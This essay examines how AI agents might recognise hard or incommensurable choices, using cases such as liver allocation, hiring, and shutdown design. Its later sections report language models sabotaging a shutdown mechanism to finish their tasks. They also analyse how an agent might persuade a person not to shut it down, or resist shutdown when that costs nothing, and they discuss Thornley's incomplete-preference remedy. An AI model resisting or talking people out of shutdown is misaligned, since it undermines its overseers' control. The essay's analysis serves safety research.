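Someone has to decide how far a donated liver may travel. Sharing livers across a country gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but long journeys cost more and can damage the organ. One possible rule, which Wang takes from a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, scores each patient by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital.

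Suppose the penalty is one point per 100 kilometres. A patient with an urgency of 35 who is 800 kilometres away scores 27, and a patient with an urgency of 30 who is 100 kilometres away scores 29, so the nearer patient gets the liver. If we halve the penalty, the scores become 31 and 29.5, and the liver goes to the sicker patient. The rule always produces a ranking because whoever set the penalty has already decided how much urgency a kilometre is worth.

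Bertsimas and colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of rules for allocating organs. For each rule they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. They could then discard every rule that another rule Pareto-dominated. The remaining rules form a Pareto front, and the researchers left policymakers to choose among them.

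Wang argues that neither a weighted sum nor a Pareto front can identify a hard choice. A weighted sum gives every option a number, so it presupposes a complete ranking. A Pareto front leaves options unranked when neither dominates the other, but the choice between them may still be easy. One rule might save 300 more lives a year than another while moving livers two kilometres further on average. Both rules could be on the front, yet nobody would hesitate between them. The front can also contain options that are equally good. A shopper may like three apples and four oranges exactly as much as one apple and seven oranges, although neither bundle dominates the other.

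Measuring how undecided an agent is doesn't help either, because an agent that gives two actions a 50 per cent chance each may be uncertain about their effects or indifferent between them. Language models can generate explanations of why a choice is hard, but Wang thinks they do this by predicting what a person would say rather than by weighing the options.

According to Wang, this inability is a problem for anyone who wants agents to act on human values. Suppose all transplant experts agree that any penalty from half a point to one point per 100 kilometres is defensible, and that none is more correct than the others. They would then regard the two patients above as incommensurable, but an agent with a penalty of one point would rank the nearer patient higher. The agent would get the comparison wrong even though the experts have nothing left to find out or disagree about. Wang calls this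 the blockage problem, because it blocks any attempt to align an agent with several values that have no exact exchange rate.

The example shows an error, but the agent's choice may not be harmful, because the experts would allow either patient to receive the liver. The harm comes from reporting the result as if it followed from the values alone. A doctor who sees scores of 29 and 27 cannot tell that an equally defensible penalty would reverse the ranking.

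Wang also describes an untrustworthiness problem. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between his mother and the Free French, we might think something was wrong with him and hesitate to let him make serious decisions for us. We may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. This argument is weaker, because a developer could train a machine to express anguish without improving its decisions. Wang also concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise incommensurability, though AI agents often have broader tasks and less supervision.

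### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang suggests replacing the single score with an ensemble of reward functions that each weight the values slightly differently. The agent prefers an option only if every function ranks it higher. If the functions disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking.

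An ensemble with one function at each end of the official's range of weights, 0.4 and 0.6 for security, ranks options as she already does. It therefore leaves P and Q unranked and passes the small-improvement test. Wang's diagnosis is too broad, because an agent that optimises with several scores can identify hard choices, even though agents with one score or only a Pareto front can't.

The design requires someone to decide which weightings are permissible. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the choice between P and Q remains hard if P's privacy score rises from 2 to 3.6. At 3.7, every function ranks P higher and the choice becomes easy, but few people believe that hard choices end so abruptly.

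An ensemble can also flag a choice as hard when the options barely differ. Suppose a law scores 8.1 on security and 1.9 on privacy, each a tenth of a point away from P's score. The functions rank it and P differently, but by only 0.02 points either way. A self-driving car picks a new path at every moment and couldn't stop for every disagreement this small, so it would need a further rule about which hard choices matter.

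The agent should report every maximal option, not only those that some function in the ensemble ranks first. If it reports only the first-ranked options among P, Q and the compromise M, the government will never learn about M, which is maximal but doesn't come first on any weight.

Wang draws two distinctions between the ensemble and robust optimisation, an established family of methods for choosing well when the correct weights are unknown. The first is that robust optimisation covers a continuous range of weights, while the ensemble contains separate precise ones. This need not make any difference, since the official's two functions give the same ranking as her whole range of weights. The second is that the ensemble's designers don't believe in a single correct weight. The machine would raise the same alarm in either case, but the distinction matters for what people do next, since more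 research could settle an uncertain choice but not an incommensurable one. Wang hasn't tested the design and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

### Stopping to ask a person

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par. On her account, the relation between the options doesn't rule out tossing a coin if they are incomparable, if we are uncertain how they compare, or if "better" is vague. But parity never makes a coin toss permissible, so a machine that faces options on a par should stop and wait for a person.

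Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her attempt to build this. The one-year project used simplified models, and recruitment was one of its main examples. When two applicants are on a par, the system flags the choice to the hiring committee. The committee decides which values matter most in this case, and this decision affects both the appointment and the algorithm's later judgements. The team also planned an app that would use a language model to guide people through hard choices and invite them to commit to an option.

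The design works only if parity exists and can be distinguished from similar cases. An ensemble's functions would disagree in the same way whether two applicants were on a par, incomparable or a borderline case of "better". But by Chang's standard, the machine must wait for a person if the applicants are on a par, and may toss a coin in the other two cases. Philosophers have argued about the difference for decades and still have no test that an engineer could use. The safest machine would ask a person whenever its functions disagreed, but then it wouldn't be detecting parity in particular.

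Feeding commitments back into the algorithm creates another difficulty. Suppose a system stores each commitment by narrowing the range of weights it allows. If the official commits to Q over P, security's weight can be at most 0.5. If she later commits to P+ over Q, it must also be at least about 0.47. Two decisions have narrowed the original range of 0.4 to 0.6 to about 0.47 to 0.5, so the system will flag far fewer choices. An official who had met other cases first might have ended up with very different weights. People may want a consistent policy of this kind, but the next applicant would face a ranking that depends on who applied before.

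Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion from parity, arguing that AI can't resolve hard choices, though people can by committing themselves to an option. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, and no such number can represent options that are on a par.

Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. Suppose that 60 of 100 female applicants and 30 of 100 male applicants would do a job well, and an algorithm has no data about them except their sex. It can estimate each woman's chance of success at 60 per cent and each man's at 30 per cent. These scores are accurate for each group, but a man who would do the job well gets half the score of an equally good woman, which seems unfair. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that fairness conditions like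 these generally conflict. Goodman infers that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one.

The proof shows that we can't have everything we want, but that is also true when one option is clearly better, so the proof doesn't support that inference. To show that two definitions are on a par, we would need something like the small-improvement test, together with a reason to reject vagueness and incomparability. The claim about objective functions is also too strong, because a designer can give an agent several of them. The moral claim that people should choose the definition themselves doesn't depend on either argument.

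Wang criticises both authors for being unclear about which kinds of AI they mean. Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT. Wang adds that neither explains why choices that are hard for us must also be hard for machines, and that asking a person would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car. These are fair complaints. Another is that Chang defines hard choices by an agent's reasons, whereas machines don't respond to reasons. But a machine could still warn us that our reasons don't settle a choice, just as a smoke alarm can warn us about a fire without fearing it. Wang also says that neither author offers a constructive proposal, but the recruitment system now at least partly answers that complaint.

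### Learning several utility functions

The designs so far need someone to supply the weights. Benavoli and colleagues show how a machine could learn several utility functions from a person's choices if she may keep more than one option. In their example, a person has two utility functions that are hidden from the program. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on them, and another scores 7.25 and 1.79, so she keeps only the first. When the first option is instead compared with one that scores 9.1 and 8.88, neither scores higher on both functions, so she keeps both options. From 100 such choices, the program learned two functions that reproduced her pattern of choices.

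The program can learn only the order of options on each function, because the official would give the same answers under any scores that kept that order. It can therefore tell her that P and Q conflict, but not how much security she would lose by choosing Q. Each function ranks all the options, so the design assumes that any two options can be compared on a single value and that they can be incomparable only when values conflict.

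The model's most important assumption is that a person who keeps both options does so because her two utility functions conflict, since the model rules out ties. She might instead have one utility function and be unable to notice a small difference between the options. Benavoli and colleagues discuss this possibility and model it separately, but the answer "both" doesn't show which case applies. Allowing that answer avoids the false preferences that forced choices produce, but it doesn't fully solve the Identification Problem.

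A machine that learns several utility functions still needs to represent its uncertainty about a person's preferences, as well as the gaps in her ranking. As in the simpler model, if she sometimes makes mistakes, the machine has a reason to consult her only if it is unsure what she wants. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility function, a program that kept only its best guess about her preferences never consulted her.

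### Giving shutdown lexical priority

Some values may matter so much that a designer doesn't want an agent to weigh them against others at all. One candidate is obeying an instruction to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

A bonus for obedience would have the same problem as the extra weight on Abe's promise, because no finite bonus is always large enough. If each task is worth up to 30 points and obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 100, an agent with four tasks left can gain up to 120 by disobeying. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

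Benavoli and colleagues therefore give obedience lexical priority. The agent first compares actions by whether they respect the person's instruction, and uses the value of the task only to break ties. If she asked for shutdown, shutting down ranks first; otherwise, staying on does. The designers would build in this obedience ranking and let the agent learn only the value of tasks. If it had to learn both from data that didn't record her instructions, it would favour whichever result people chose more often.

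This design ranks all actions completely, so nothing in it is incommensurable, but it has the trouble with risk that absolute rules usually have. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. Even so, an agent that gave obedience strict priority might repeatedly stop work to check that its shutdown button was still connected, since any reduction in the risk of disobeying would outrank all its tasks.

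The model also assumes that the agent can't influence the person's instruction, but a real agent may be able to. If obeying an instruction to shut down and obeying an instruction to stay on both count as perfect obedience, but the agent gets more done when it stays on, the tie-breaking layer favours talking the person out of shutting it down.

### Gaps put in on purpose

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied that danger. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise his theorems, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

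Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent can prefer one course of events to another if both end in shutdown at the same time, but it has no preference between courses of events that end at different times. For example, an agent that collects coins might prefer two coins to one if shutdown comes at noon in both cases, or at five in both cases. But it has no preference between any number of coins with shutdown at noon and any number with shutdown at five.

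The designer needs options that stay unranked after one of them is improved, like Raz's two careers. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because a single extra coin would break the tie. The agent would then have a reason to bring about an early shutdown whenever that yielded more coins.

A gap in the agent's ranking doesn't by itself stop the agent from resisting shutdown. Paying a guard one coin to delay shutdown leads to a later shutdown with fewer coins, which the agent can't rank against an earlier shutdown with more. So Thornley adds a rule that the agent must reject an action if an alternative does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for some. The agent rejects the bribe because it costs a coin no matter when shutdown comes. But the rule would permit resisting shutdown if doing so cost nothing.

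In experiments published in 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button postponed shutdown. They reduced the reward for a shutdown time each time an agent repeated it, so the best strategy was to vary the shutdown time at random and collect as many coins as possible before it. The agents learned to do roughly this, which shows that training can produce the intended behaviour in a very simple world. The result is much weaker evidence that training would work for an agent that can write software or persuade its users.

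Repeated choices raise a further objection. An agent can protect itself from money pumps by never taking an option worse than one it has turned down. But suppose it turns down three coins with shutdown at five, and later has to choose between two coins with shutdown at five and one coin with shutdown at noon. Its policy rules out the two coins because they are worse than the three it turned down, so the earlier offer gives it a reason to favour shutdown at noon. A designer would have to choose between letting the agent be exploited and letting old offers influence whether it resists shutdown.

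In Thornley's design, the agent has incomplete preferences because the designer wants it to. The design doesn't rest on any claim about human values. The people who use the agent may well prefer it to work until five, and their ranking could be complete.

### Are there any correct weights?

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed set of weights on human values could be correct. The argument starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that these values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, better data won't reveal the proper balance between free expression and user safety on a website, because "there is no right weighting to know." Spizzirri adds that keeping a Pareto front only delays the problem. When the agent acts, it must use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and people can't answer every question.

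The objection to a single set of weights is sound if Berlin's view implies that some options are incommensurable, but a plurality of values doesn't imply this by itself. Spizzirri is also too quick to say that an agent abandons its claim to be aligned when it picks arbitrarily. If two options are both maximal, our values permit either, and a person in the agent's place could do no better by consulting those values.

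Spizzirri criticizes specifications that designers freeze and proposes instead an agent whose values keep developing. Revision would help when circumstances change. For instance, "consent" may need a new definition once people grow attached to an assistant that can win their trust. But if no weights are correct, revised weights won't be correct either, so the argument from incommensurability counts equally against fixed and revisable weights. It gives designers a reason to use a range of weights, whether or not they update that range.

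### Who should resolve a hard choice?

According to Wang, an agent that has identified a hard choice can ask a person, pick at random, or resolve the choice itself by coming to prefer one option.

Sartre's student could have picked an option by tossing a coin and still had no preference. To resolve his choice in Wang's sense, he would have had to reconsider his aims and, in a way, remake himself. Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent revise its objectives this freely. Some programs adjust their own rewards, but within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

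It isn't clear that anyone should want an agent that can rewrite its aims to settle a hard choice. It might adopt aims that its users reject, and its decisions would be even harder to explain. In its favour, Wang suggests that if we ever want to hold agents accountable for hard choices, they may have to resolve them, because a random pick cuts the link between an agent's internal states and what it does. But we would still hold a surgeon responsible for deciding to toss a coin, so this gives us little reason to build an agent that changes its own objectives.

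Whether an agent should ask a person depends partly on how much time there is. A transplant committee can't meet every time a liver becomes available, but it can spend months deciding how much distance should count. If it settles on a range of penalties for distance and two patients remain unranked, a lottery is quick and may be fairer than always favouring the nearer one. If the two patients were on a par, Chang would object to the lottery and want a person to commit to one of them, though it is hard to see why the other patient should find a stranger's commitment easier to accept than a fair lottery.

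Choosing the range is itself a hard choice, and Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (2021) that such choices are political. They take Chang's idea of parity, which she developed for a single chooser, and apply it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. They distinguish norms that a machine hasn't learned yet from norms that don't exist until people agree on them. More data can help only with the first kind, so they want developers to create channels through which the people affected can shape a system's design.

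Disagreement between people is a different problem from incommensurability. A patient in a remote region and the manager of a city hospital may each have a complete ranking of the allocation rules and still disagree. An ensemble with one function for each of them would classify the choice as hard, although neither person finds it hard. Asking "a human" wouldn't settle their dispute, because the patient and the manager would give different answers.
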